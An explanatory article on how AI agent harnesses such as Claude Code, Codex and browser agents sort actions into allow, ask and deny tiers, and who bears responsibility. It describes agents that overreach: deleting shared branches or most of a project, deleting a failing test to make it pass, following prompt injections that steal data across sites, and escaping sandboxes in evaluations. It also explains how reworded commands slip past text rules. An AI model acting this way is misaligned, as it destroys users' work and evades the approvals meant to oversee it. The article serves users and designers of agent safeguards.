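# How permission tiers in AI agents divide responsibility between model, user and vendor

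## What is a permission tier, and who makes the decision?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or clicking buttons on a web page. The best-known agents are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. A wrong action can destroy work or expose a password, so the software assigns each action to a permission tier before the action takes effect. The tier determines whether the action runs at once (allow), waits until someone has decided (ask) or is refused (deny).

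Engineers call the software that does the sorting the harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, define it as the layer between a model and its environment, which excludes both the model and the files the agent works on. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, also separates it from the platform, the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent to its users. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it, a description that *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes up. Usage varies slightly. In an April 2026 post, Anthropic listed tools as a component separate from the harness, while Gertler and colleagues count the interfaces to tools as part of it. Both place the permission checks in the harness.

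### One deletion, step by step

Suppose a user opens a coding agent in a project folder and types "clean up the old files". The harness sends that sentence to the model, together with descriptions of the tools the model can use. The model only produces text, so it cannot delete anything itself. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the input for it. Here the model first returns a call to list the folder's contents. It then returns a call to the shell tool, which passes commands to the operating system. The command in this call would delete a subfolder named "archive" and everything in it.

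Nothing has happened to the files yet. The harness compares the call with any standing rules, which a user or an administrator set earlier to allow, ask or deny. A rule that denies this delete command would block it. If no rule covers the call, the outcome depends on the permission mode, a setting for the whole session.

In Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in late 2026, the mode alone can change what happens to the archive folder. In manual mode, Claude Code stops and prompts the user for approval. In acceptEdits mode, it runs the command without a prompt, because that mode approves common file commands inside the working folder, including deletion. In auto mode, a second model reviews the call and decides in the user's place; its default instructions are to block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. In dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses any call that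 would otherwise have led to a prompt. In bypass mode, the command runs without a prompt or review, although a few targets, such as the user's whole home folder, still get special handling.

In Manual mode the user now sees an approval prompt. The example in Anthropic's permissions documentation has a short description, the text of the command and four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands like this one; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. For a shell command, choosing "don't ask again" also creates a standing rule that covers later sessions in the same code repository.

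Once a command is approved, the harness passes it to the operating system, where a sandbox may still restrict it. A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system or a container, on which files and networks the agent can reach. It would probably not protect the archive folder, because an agent has to be able to change the project it is working on. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can still delete the working folder. Gertler and colleagues call such a case "a permission failure inside an intact sandbox". The sandbox itself can also fail, and a cautious approval policy cannot contain a process that has already broken out. Gertler and colleagues note that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems outside them. That set-up did not have the safeguards of OpenAI's released products.

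Finally, the harness returns the result to the model, and the model makes its next call. A session can repeat this loop hundreds of times, according to Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. If the harness asked the user to approve every call, the user would soon develop approval fatigue, which means paying less attention after many similar prompts.

### The parties that can decide

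The user appears in this sequence at the beginning, and after that perhaps not at all. Other parties make many of the choices.

The acting model makes an early decision when it proposes deleting files instead of something milder, such as moving them or asking which ones count as old. Written instructions can influence that choice, but they do not bind the harness. In Claude Code, the harness enforces permission rules, not the model, so a request to "be careful with the archive" changes what the model is likely to attempt but not which actions are permitted.

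The user can answer prompts, write standing rules and pick a mode. In a company, an administrator may already have made some of these choices. Anthropic's late-2026 documentation describes managed settings that users cannot override. An administrator can use them to disable bypass mode, or to apply only the administrator's permission rules and ignore those in users' settings.

The vendor decides for users who have not chosen a setting. It writes the defaults, the built-in list of harmless commands and the automated reviewer's instructions. These choices can immediately move a decision from one party to another. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). For subscribers who had never changed the setting, a model began answering most of the prompts they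 had previously answered themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which compared five commercial agents, found that Codex had an equivalent reviewer in mid-2026 but that OpenAI left it off by default.

A tool's author can also influence the decision. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a host application connect a model to tools offered by separate servers. In late 2026, an MCP tool's author could mark the tool as requiring user interaction, and Claude Code would then prompt the user even if the user had written a rule allowing that tool.

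Users can't always easily tell from the screen which party is deciding. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude then created an email draft without asking. A log entry marked the call as not requiring approval, and Claude, when asked, said it had inferred permission from their request. They concluded that a model was sometimes reviewing actions that were labeled as needing a human decision, though they could not confirm the mechanism because the product is closed. Although creating a draft is a minor action, a user who relied on the label would have been wrong about who was deciding.

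### Four causes of a dangerous action

The user may have wanted the archive deleted. If not, the deletion is an out-of-scope action, meaning that it goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent understands the goal and takes more initiative than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a codebase). The agent issued a delete command for branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies.
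- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges how far an action reaches. It might take the archive folder for leftover test output when the folder holds the only copy of something.
- **Prompt injection.** Someone has hidden instructions in content the agent reads, to turn it from the user's task. A text file in the project could carry an instruction to delete the backups.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it.

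Anthropic blocks the action whichever of the four causes is behind it. That is reasonable for a harness, since any of them could produce the same delete command. The cause matters more when assigning responsibility. A clearer request might have prevented an overeager deletion, but it would do little against an attacker's hidden text, and a user can hardly be expected to detect a misaligned model from a one-line command.

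Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 76 the model pursued a wrong goal, in 50 it understood the task but widened its scope, in 27 it used a tool incorrectly, and in 21 it followed injected instructions. A report could fall under several of these categories, and there was none for misalignment. Ordinary misjudgement was the most common cause, which fits Anthropic's decision to tune its reviewer mainly to the first two causes. The counts don't show how often each problem occurs, because people report the damage they notice, and they are less likely to notice stolen data than a missing folder.

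### Deciding, preventing and paying

Suppose the archive folder held the only copy of a client's survey data. "Who is responsible?" can mean who decided to let the command run, who could have prevented the harm, or who bears the loss.

The party that makes a decision, the party that could have prevented the harm, and the party that bears the loss can all be different. Suppose a user at a small firm told an agent in auto mode to "clean up", and it deleted a client's data. The vendor's automated reviewer made the decision, interpreting "clean up" as permission to delete. The firm's administrator could have prevented the harm by requiring a prompt for delete commands or keeping a backup, but never saw the command. The client bears the loss, at least at first, because its data is gone. Whether the client can recover money from the firm, or the firm from the vendor, depends on contracts and law.

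In Manual mode the user would have made the decision, but perhaps without much ability to prevent the harm, because the prompt shows the command and not the files it would remove. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts were among the causes in 31 of their reports. The harness vendor could have shown a list of the files. The user could also have opened the folder and looked, which takes seconds and is reasonable to expect for a single deletion. It is less reasonable to expect at the hundredth prompt of the afternoon, because the ability to prevent harm depends partly on how much effort prevention takes.

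*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's 1987 economic analysis of accident law to agents: liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and where several parties can each reduce it, a rule that spares one of them gives that party too little reason to try. It argues that current rules do badly by this standard because the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability while the designer of the faulty layer behind it is not. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects to putting the full burden on any one party in the chain from developer to user, because that party would then be liable for things outside its knowledge and control. Neither argument absolves the user, but both treat the user's approval as one of several contributions to the harm.

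Being able to prevent a harm is also different from having a duty to prevent it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, asked separately whether a party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. The administrator in the example clearly could have prevented the harm, but who pays also depends on whether the administrator had a duty to the client to do so.

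Zhong and colleagues traced causes to the model in 168 of their 290 reports, to the harness in 218 and to the user in 105. These counts total 491, so many reports involve more than one party. (The study excluded cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action, which lowers the user count.) In 80 of the 105 user cases, the user had let actions run without approval prompts. One Cursor user chose to turn off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The model later decided on its own to delete 90% of the project.

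### What the user has to supply

Each arrangement relies on the user for something different.

| Arrangement | Who or what decides on the deletion | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The user, at that moment | Attention at every action |
| Standing rules | The user or an administrator, in advance | Foresight about which actions will come up |
| Automated reviewer | A second model | A clear statement of the task |
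| Sandbox | Whoever set the limits | Correct configuration |
| Bypass mode | The acting model | Acceptance of all outcomes |

Permission tiers depend partly on people's attention and foresight, which can be hard to supply. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests they pay little attention to them. Deciding in advance which files an agent may use is difficult because the files it needs change with the task. A sandbox protects an archive folder only if someone has already put it out of the agent's reach.

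Users have to state permission more clearly than they would in ordinary conversation. To clear a block by Claude Code's reviewer in late 2026, a user had to name both the action and what specifically made it dangerous. "Clean up the old files" would not count as permission to destroy the archive, and "you can delete things" probably would not either, but "delete the archive folder" might. Anthropic also examined dangerous actions that the reviewer had wrongly allowed. In most of them, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent when it was not.

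Bypass mode assigns responsibility to the user most explicitly. The first time a user starts an interactive Claude Code session with it enabled, Anthropic shows a warning that asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. If they decline, the program exits. Accepting gives the user no new way to prevent a bad deletion. Their only protection is what they set up beforehand, either deny rules, which still apply in this mode, or an isolated container with nothing valuable inside. Anthropic recommends running bypass mode only in that kind of environment.

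## How does a coding agent decide whether to run, ask or refuse?

Deny rules hold even in bypass mode because Claude Code checks them before it considers the mode. In late 2026 Anthropic documented the checks as six steps:

1. Hooks run first. A hook is a small program that a user or administrator has registered to inspect tool calls. It can refuse a call, force a prompt or approve.
2. If a deny rule matches, Claude Code refuses the call, even if a hook approved it.
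3. If an ask rule matches, Claude Code asks, again whatever the hook returned.
4. The permission mode applies. Bypass mode approves almost everything that gets this far, acceptEdits approves file edits, and Manual and dontAsk pass the call along.
5. If an allow rule matches, the call runs. So do calls that never need approval, such as reading a file in the project folder.
6. Whatever remains goes to the user, or to code that a developer has written to answer for the user. In dontAsk mode Claude Code refuses it instead.

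Auto mode departs from this order in one way that matters later: an allow rule settles most calls before the automated reviewer sees them.

The agent checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, one rule denies every command for `aws`, the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud, so adding a second rule to allow the `aws` command that lists stored files has no effect. The same order applies across rules from different sources. If the company's, the project's or the user's settings deny a tool, the other two cannot allow it.

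A project's settings file may come from a stranger who published the code. Claude Code therefore applies the file's deny and ask rules immediately, but applies its allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them.

A "mod", an add-on whose code runs inside Claude Code, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. An individual subscriber who installs a mod is therefore trusting its author not to override their deny rules.

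### The modes

Rules cover only the actions someone anticipated. The permission mode determines how the agent handles the rest. The table follows the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, with changes from the November version.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads, including a built-in list of read-only commands | Claude Code prompts |
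| acceptEdits | Reads, file edits and common file commands in the working folder | Claude Code prompts |
| plan | Reads, plus exploratory commands that the automated reviewer approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| auto | Reads, edits in the working folder, and whatever the automated reviewer approves | The reviewer blocks them |
| dontAsk | Reads, and anything an allow rule covers | Claude Code refuses |
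| bypass | Nearly everything | A short list still prompts or fails |

Every mode except bypass gives extra protection to some files, including git's version-control records, the scripts that run when a terminal opens, and Claude Code's own settings. An allow rule in a settings file can't approve changes to these files in advance. An agent that could freely edit its own settings could also change its own permissions.

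In Claude Code's bypass mode, deny rules still block calls, ask rules still prompt the user, and hooks can still refuse calls. Allow rules have no effect because the mode already approves whatever they would cover. Claude Code also stops for tools whose author or organisation requires an answer from a person, and for commands that would delete what Anthropic calls critical paths, such as the root of the disk, the user's home folder or the working folder itself.

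Responsibility for a decision can shift quickly. In September 2026, the automated reviewer decided whether to allow those deletions in auto mode, but by November Claude Code was asking the user in the terminal. If the user doesn't answer before a two-minute countdown ends, Claude Code refuses the command and the model continues with something else. From version 2.1.311, users can also turn off the prompt in bypass mode by setting a variable before starting the program. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands.

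### Four commands in three modes

Suppose a developer writes three standing rules. The first allows `git *`, where the asterisk stands for any text, so that the agent can use git freely. The second requires the agent to ask before running `git push *`, which sends work to a shared server. The third forbids it to read `.env`, a file where programmers often keep passwords and keys.

The agent then tries four commands. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes to the files git tracks. `git push origin main` publishes the work. `cat .env` prints the secrets file. `npm test` runs the project's tests, and no rule mentions it.

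| Command | Manual | Auto | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | Runs (allow rule) | Runs (allow rule) | Runs (mode) |
| `git push origin main` | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| `cat .env` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| `npm test` | Asks the user | Automated reviewer decides | Runs (mode) |

The push triggers a prompt, as the developer intended, because it matches both the allow rule and the ask rule, and the ask rule takes precedence. For the same reason, a developer who wanted a prompt for every git command except `git commit` couldn't get it by combining a broad ask rule with an allow rule for `git commit`.

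Only its rule protects the secrets file. Without that rule, the agent would print the file in Manual mode with no prompt, because `cat` is on the built-in read-only list and the file is in the project folder. Auto mode would also allow it, since Anthropic lists reading `.env` among the actions its reviewer allows by default. Manual mode prompts for changes and network access but mostly not for reading, which a user who picks it to review every action may not expect.

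The troubling row is `git reset --hard`. The developer probably wrote the allow rule to save a few prompts on everyday commands such as `git log` and `git commit`, but it makes auto mode less protective than it would be with no rules. Without rules, the reviewer would presume that `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted work and block it by default. With the allow rule, which applies first in Anthropic's documented order, the command never reaches the reviewer.

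When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that amount to permission to run any code, such as one covering every shell command or every Python program. A wildcard for git is not on Anthropic's list of suspended rules. The developer could fix the problem by allowing `git log *` and `git commit *` separately, or by adding an ask rule for `git reset *`.

### What a rule about text can miss

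Claude Code applies the git rules by comparing text. Before the comparison, it splits a chained command into its parts and looks past common wrappers, such as a time limit placed in front of the real command. A chained command runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies, but a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about any command it can't fully parse.

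The command to make a program do something can usually be worded in several ways, and a rule catches only the wordings it describes. Anthropic says that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, the rule on `.env` stops Claude's own file tools and the familiar commands for reading files, but not a script that opens the file.

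Lecture slides from UT Austin describe such patterns as guardrails against accidents, which seems about right. An overeager or mistaken agent will mostly write the ordinary form of a command, and the rule will catch it. Someone who has planted a prompt injection can influence the wording, so a text rule is a poor defence there. Allow rules have the opposite weakness because they can match far more than their author intended, as `git *` did, and that can go wrong even without an attacker.

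*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) separates four layers of control: instructions to the model, permission rules, the sandbox, and isolation by the operating system. Only the instructions are advisory; the other three are enforced. Soldani considers confusion between the layers the most common cause of losing control of an agent. Permission rules are checked against the description of an action, while the sandbox limits what the action can do once it is running.

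### Codex: a boundary and a policy

OpenAI designed Codex around that second kind of limit. OpenAI's *Sandbox* (May 2026 version) describes two separate controls. The sandbox mode sets what the operating system will let a command do, and the approval policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask.

The sandbox has three common modes. In `read-only`, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write`, it can also edit files and run routine commands inside the workspace, which is the current project folder plus temporary folders. In `danger-full-access`, it has no file or network limits.

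The approval policy also has three common settings. Under `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under `on-request`, it works inside the sandbox without asking and asks when it needs to act outside it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026) recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for folders under version control. Network access is off with these settings. For other folders it recommends read-only, presumably because a bad edit there is hard to undo.

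An approval prompt therefore means something different in Codex than in Claude Code. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user is usually deciding whether an action may happen at all. Codex's recommended set-up already permits ordinary work inside the workspace, so the user is usually deciding whether a command may leave the sandbox to reach the internet or change files elsewhere. Calls to connected apps can also trigger prompts. Requests to leave the sandbox come up less often, but each approval matters more because it lifts a limit that would have contained a mistake.

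Keeping the two controls separate also lets a user turn off prompts but keep the protection. With `never` and `workspace-write`, Codex does what it can inside the boundary and can't ask to leave it. This is a bypass mode in that it has neither prompts nor a reviewer, but the operating system still enforces the limits. To remove those limits too, the user has to choose full access with the `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` flag. Claude Code's bypass mode removes the prompts and leaves the user to supply the container.

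Changing who answers an agent's approval requests doesn't change the boundary of its workspace. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page from September 2026, describes three choices for the user: asking for approval, Auto-review and full access. Auto-review keeps the same workspace boundary as asking for approval, but a second model reviews requests to cross it.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the settings that OpenAI uses for its own staff. The company forbids full access, turns on Auto-review, and allows network traffic only to expected destinations, with approval needed for unfamiliar ones. It also sets rules for individual commands, which let some harmless ones, such as viewing proposed code changes on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without a prompt. The rules can also block dangerous commands or require approval for them.

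### How many decisions reach the user

Of the four commands in the earlier example, `npm test` runs without a prompt under Codex's recommended settings, provided the tests don't need the network. `git push` needs the network, so Codex asks. `git reset --hard` has to write to git's records, which the default sandbox makes read-only, so Codex should have to ask then too. `cat .env` runs without a prompt because the sandbox limits writing much more than reading.

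With no standing rules, Claude Code's Manual mode would send three of the four commands to the user, and Codex would send two. The gap widens over a working session, which is mostly editing and testing. If an agent edits a file and runs the tests thirty times each, Codex would never prompt the user. Manual mode could prompt sixty times if the user answers each prompt with a plain yes, or as few as two times if the user picks the lasting answers, which cover edits until the session ends and the test command from then on.

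An agent that prompts less often does not necessarily prompt about the right actions. Codex asked about the reset, which Claude Code let through because of a careless rule, but it exposed the secrets file, which Claude Code's deny rule protected. OpenAI's *Permissions* (July 2026) describes a beta feature, permission profiles, that lets Codex users prevent such exposure by marking particular files as unreadable. The sandbox then stops the commands Codex runs from reading those files, however the commands are worded. In a Codex profile, a more specific path rule overrides a broader one, so a user can deny access to the whole Documents folder but allow it for one project inside. Claude Code does not permit that exception because it applies deny rules first.

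Other vendors offer variations on the same controls. CoCo, an agent from the data-platform company Snowflake, has a separate approval mode for each chat. CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules* describes rules in the same format as Claude Code's, and Bike4Mind's *CLI Sandbox* describes a sandbox that the user has to switch on. The documentation for all three products is undated.

| Agent | Main controls | Setting that stops most prompts |
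|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (November 2026) | Deny, ask and allow rules, then a mode; optional sandbox | Auto or bypass mode |
| Codex (May to September 2026) | Sandbox mode plus approval policy | Auto-review, or the `never` policy |
| Snowflake CoCo | Approval mode for each chat | Auto (in preview) or Bypass Approvals, which also covers database commands |
| CodeBuddy | Rules for a whole tool or for particular uses of it | `bypassPermissions` mode |
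| Bike4Mind | Optional sandbox, off by default | Auto-allow, for commands inside the sandbox |

### What a sandbox changes, and what it costs

An approval prompt protects the user only if the user reads it. A sandbox needs attention only when somebody sets its boundary, which then applies to every command in the same way. OpenAI cites reduced approval fatigue as a reason to have one. With the auto-allow setting in Claude Code's optional sandbox, commands inside the sandbox run without prompts, but deny rules and specific ask rules, such as the one on `git push`, still apply. Inventive HQ, a second-hand source, cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use, which doesn't show whether the sandbox reduced damage.

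Users may have to set up a sandbox before they can rely on it. Codex's sandbox works on a Mac without any set-up. In May 2026, OpenAI told Linux users to install an extra program first, and Ubuntu 24.04 could also need a security profile. Claude Code needs extra software on Linux too. Anthropic wrote in the same month that if the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code would show a warning and run commands without it, unless an administrator had made this a hard failure. A user who missed the warning could wrongly believe the commands were sandboxed.

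A sandbox may also cover less than people assume. Claude Code's built-in sandbox limits shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic notes that built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks fall outside it, and that covering them requires running all of Claude Code inside a container or similar boundary. The University of Vermont's IT department says the most common mistake is thinking that the built-in sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

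Blocked network access is probably the drawback of sandboxing that users notice most. An agent without a connection can't download a missing software library or publish its work. The user can approve each request, list the permitted sites in advance, or open the network completely. Each exception makes the agent more useful but weakens the boundary. By default, Claude Code can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt. An allow rule for `git *`, for example, would do this for any git command. A strict setting turns these retries off.

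Even a well-configured sandbox can't detect whether the user wanted an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent deletes the test. The edit stays inside the project and needs no network access, so neither Codex's recommended settings nor Claude Code's auto-allow setting would make the agent ask for approval. The user has to find the deletion afterwards by reading the changes.

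OpenAI advises Codex users to do that, and to commit their work often so they can return to an earlier version. Codex's default sandbox keeps git's records read-only, which protects earlier commits from a bad command in the workspace. This would not have saved the client's survey data in the archive folder unless someone had already committed it.

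## When does a browser agent stop and ask?

Browser agents, which read web pages and then click and type on them, often take actions such as making a payment or sending an email. These can't be undone as easily as a deleted file can be restored from an earlier commit. They are also harder for the harness to classify. The text of `git push` is enough to predict roughly what the command will do, but a click may reach the harness as little more than a position on the screen. Depending on the page, the same click can open a menu or send money.

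*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a "semantic gap" between the level at which people state a policy ("don't spend money") and the level at which software can enforce it. Blocking one kind of browser action does little to close the gap. In preliminary experiments for *ceLLMate* (2025), which proposes a sandbox for browser agents, researchers removed an agent's tool for opening a web address directly, but the agent could still reach the same page through a search engine.

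The agent may also be using the accounts the user is logged in to. Under the same-origin policy, browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading the user's data on another, but an agent that reads several tabs can carry information between sites. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington paper, demonstrated such a theft in ChatGPT Atlas, then OpenAI's browser, and found the preconditions for it in Chrome with Gemini, Claude's Chrome extension and Perplexity's Comet. The theft depends on a successful prompt injection, and almost any page can contain one. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists user reviews and embedded third-party content among the places where an injection can appear, so a user who trusts a website may still be exposed to strangers who write on it.

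### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Claude work in the user's own browser. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. Manual asks the user before each action, Auto uses an automated reviewer, and Skip is a bypass mode.

In Manual mode, when Claude asks for approval depends on which side panel the user has. In the older "classic" panel, Claude first proposes a plan listing the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works on its own within it, but has to ask before visiting any other site and before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The newer panel runs on Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. There, Claude asks before each action instead of proposing a plan, and the user can allow the action once, refuse it, or allow all further actions on that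 website.

Auto is the default in the Cowork panel. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking at every step. Anthropic still advises users to supervise closely, or switch to Manual, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

A user can also select "Always allow actions on this site" to give Claude standing permission to act there. Claude must still ask before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation. Anthropic recommends the setting only for sites the user completely trusts, because Claude may take unintended actions anywhere on the site.

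Two further lists apply in every mode. Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations, enter potentially sensitive information or permanently delete things such as emails and files. Anthropic prohibits it altogether from making purchases, creating accounts, handling sensitive card or ID data, trading investments and modifying system files, among other things. In the 30 August 2026 version of the lists, Anthropic also prohibited permanent deletion, but by 12 November a user could authorise it.

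The lists are also less firm than Claude Code's deny rules appear to be. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in Skip mode, but also that four kinds of action require explicit permission in every mode, and it doesn't reconcile the two statements. The prohibited list includes giving investment advice and following instructions found in emails or web pages. A harness can't check for either as simply as it checks a web address, so these prohibitions probably depend on the model's training and on classifiers. The late-November version of Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* prohibits Claude from entering sensitive data at all, while the permissions guide allows it with permission. The safety page also makes users responsible for any purchases Claude makes, although Claude isn't supposed to make purchases.

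Anthropic reports that injection attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests, but it still recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, health or government accounts. The profile serves the same purpose as the container Anthropic recommends for Claude Code's bypass mode.

### Google's limits on sites and actions

Google launched auto browse, its agent in Chrome, in January 2026. On 4 December 2026, it extended the feature to subscribers on a cheaper plan in the United States and India, according to *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026).

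Parker, of the Chrome security team, described the design in December 2025. One model reads web pages and plans the next action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal and can veto it. After a veto, the planning model tries again, and repeated failures can return control to the user. Google Cloud describes the critic as part of auto browse.

The critic receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so an attacker can't address it directly through a page. This also leaves it with less context. It could probably detect that visiting a bank has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt, but it may not be able to detect that the shirt in the basket is the wrong size. Anthropic's automated check in Chrome, by contrast, can see the latest screenshot, which gives it more context but may also expose it to whatever an attacker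 has put on the page.

Google also limits where the agent can go. For each task, a gating function that isn't exposed to untrusted web content sorts relevant sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Data from the readable sites can pass only to the writable ones. An injected instruction in a hotel review shouldn't be able to send the agent to the user's email, though it could still cause harm on the hotel's own site. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

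Chrome asks the user before the agent visits banking or medical sites on a fixed list, and before Google Password Manager signs in to a site. In the July 2026 version of Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user also reviews a plan and clicks "Start Task", a step that was not in the April version. This plan doesn't limit the agent to sites the user has approved, as the plan in Claude's classic panel does. Google warns that Gemini chooses the sites and may share personal information with them.

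During the task, Gemini is meant to ask before sending messages, submitting forms, scheduling events or modifying the user's data. It hands the browser back to the user to accept terms of service, create an account or complete a payment. 9to5Google (2026) reported at launch that the user also had to press the button to post on social media. Another Google agent, Gemini Spark, gained access to Chrome and the user's signed-in accounts in July 2026. *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) reports that Spark also needs approval for sensitive actions.

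Google doesn't guarantee that the agent will pause before every action on this list. Parker wrote that it "will try to pause" before consequential actions, and Google's help page says Gemini might mistakenly make a purchase without permission. Google calls monitoring the most important protection and makes the user responsible for unexpected results. But auto browse lets users switch to another tab while a task runs, and users who do that aren't monitoring it much.

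### OpenAI's change of approach

OpenAI once relied more openly on the user to watch the agent. Its Atlas browser, launched in October 2025, had an agent mode that could use the user's logged-in accounts. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, as of June 2026 the agent paused on sensitive sites, such as banks', to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out, without their existing cookies, which limited what a successful attack could reach. Michael and Roesner found no permissions that users could set in ChatGPT's agent mode in mid-2026.

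The programmer Simon Willison was unimpressed on launch day. He wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that the main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing". OpenAI's security chief published a fuller account of the defences the next day.

OpenAI no longer offers either product. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working, and OpenAI has since confirmed its retirement. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs the agent's users to ChatGPT Work, a product for longer tasks. Users can choose a cloud browser on OpenAI's computers, a browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app, or an extension for their own Chrome.

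The choice of browser now partly replaces logged-out mode. The extension uses the user's signed-in Chrome profile, while the other two keep their own cookies and start signed out of the user's accounts. But once a user signs in to a site through the cloud browser, the session stays available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes two layers of approval as of late November 2026. By default, ChatGPT asks before opening each new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT review addresses and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. ChatGPT is also supposed to ask before an action that is hard to reverse or creates a real-world commitment, such as a payment, even on a site the user has allowed. In July, OpenAI said the cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments.

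This arrangement nearly reverses Atlas's rule on watching. The cloud browser can keep working after the user has shut down their computer, and it waits when it needs an answer. The user therefore depends on ChatGPT to recognise when it should ask.

The Chrome extension also asks about each new site, and the user can allow it for one chat or permanently. Users can turn these questions off, but OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* labelled that option "Elevated Risk" in June 2026. Users can't permanently allow requests to read their browsing history. For the desktop app's browser, OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that ChatGPT asks for confirmation immediately before it sends sensitive information, even when the user has already approved the site or the task. Text on a website doesn't count as the user's approval.

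OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for people who handle especially sensitive data (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*, 2026). It removes capabilities instead of asking the user about them. According to the October version of OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of pages, and agent mode is off. An injected instruction can still enter through a cached page or an uploaded file and distort an answer, but it has fewer ways to send data out. The mode doesn't affect Codex's network access, and users with personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat. OpenAI's list doesn't name the cloud browser, but the restriction to cached pages presumably rules it out.

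### What one approval covers

The three companies divide permission into similar units but combine them differently.

| Unit of permission | Where it appears | What the user has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | Claude's Manual mode | Every step, and the page it affects |
| Site | Claude's "always allow"; OpenAI's website prompts | The address, then whatever the agent does there |
| Plan | Claude's classic panel; Google's auto browse | Whether the plan fits the request, and whether the agent keeps to it |
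| Kind of consequence | All three companies | The details of the step that needs confirmation |

Per-site permission is the easiest of these to enforce, because the browser can check which address it is on. But it is crude, since permission to use an email site could cover both searching for a receipt and archiving a year of correspondence. Google's split between reading and acting narrows the permission a little.

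*AC4A* (2026), a research system, goes further and grants access to individual parts of a page. In its example, an agent with permission to read a player's game history sees the history, but a solid box covers each delete button until the user also grants permission to write. The system doesn't rely on the agent's judgement to place the box, but somebody has to produce a configuration file for each site that maps the parts of the page to permissions.

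Permission by consequence comes closest to what users care about, since most people mind losing money more than visiting an unfamiliar shop. It also interrupts them only occasionally. But the software first has to recognise that a click will have the consequence, which brings back the semantic gap. If it fails to recognise a purchase, the user never gets the prompt they were told to expect.

### Booking a flight

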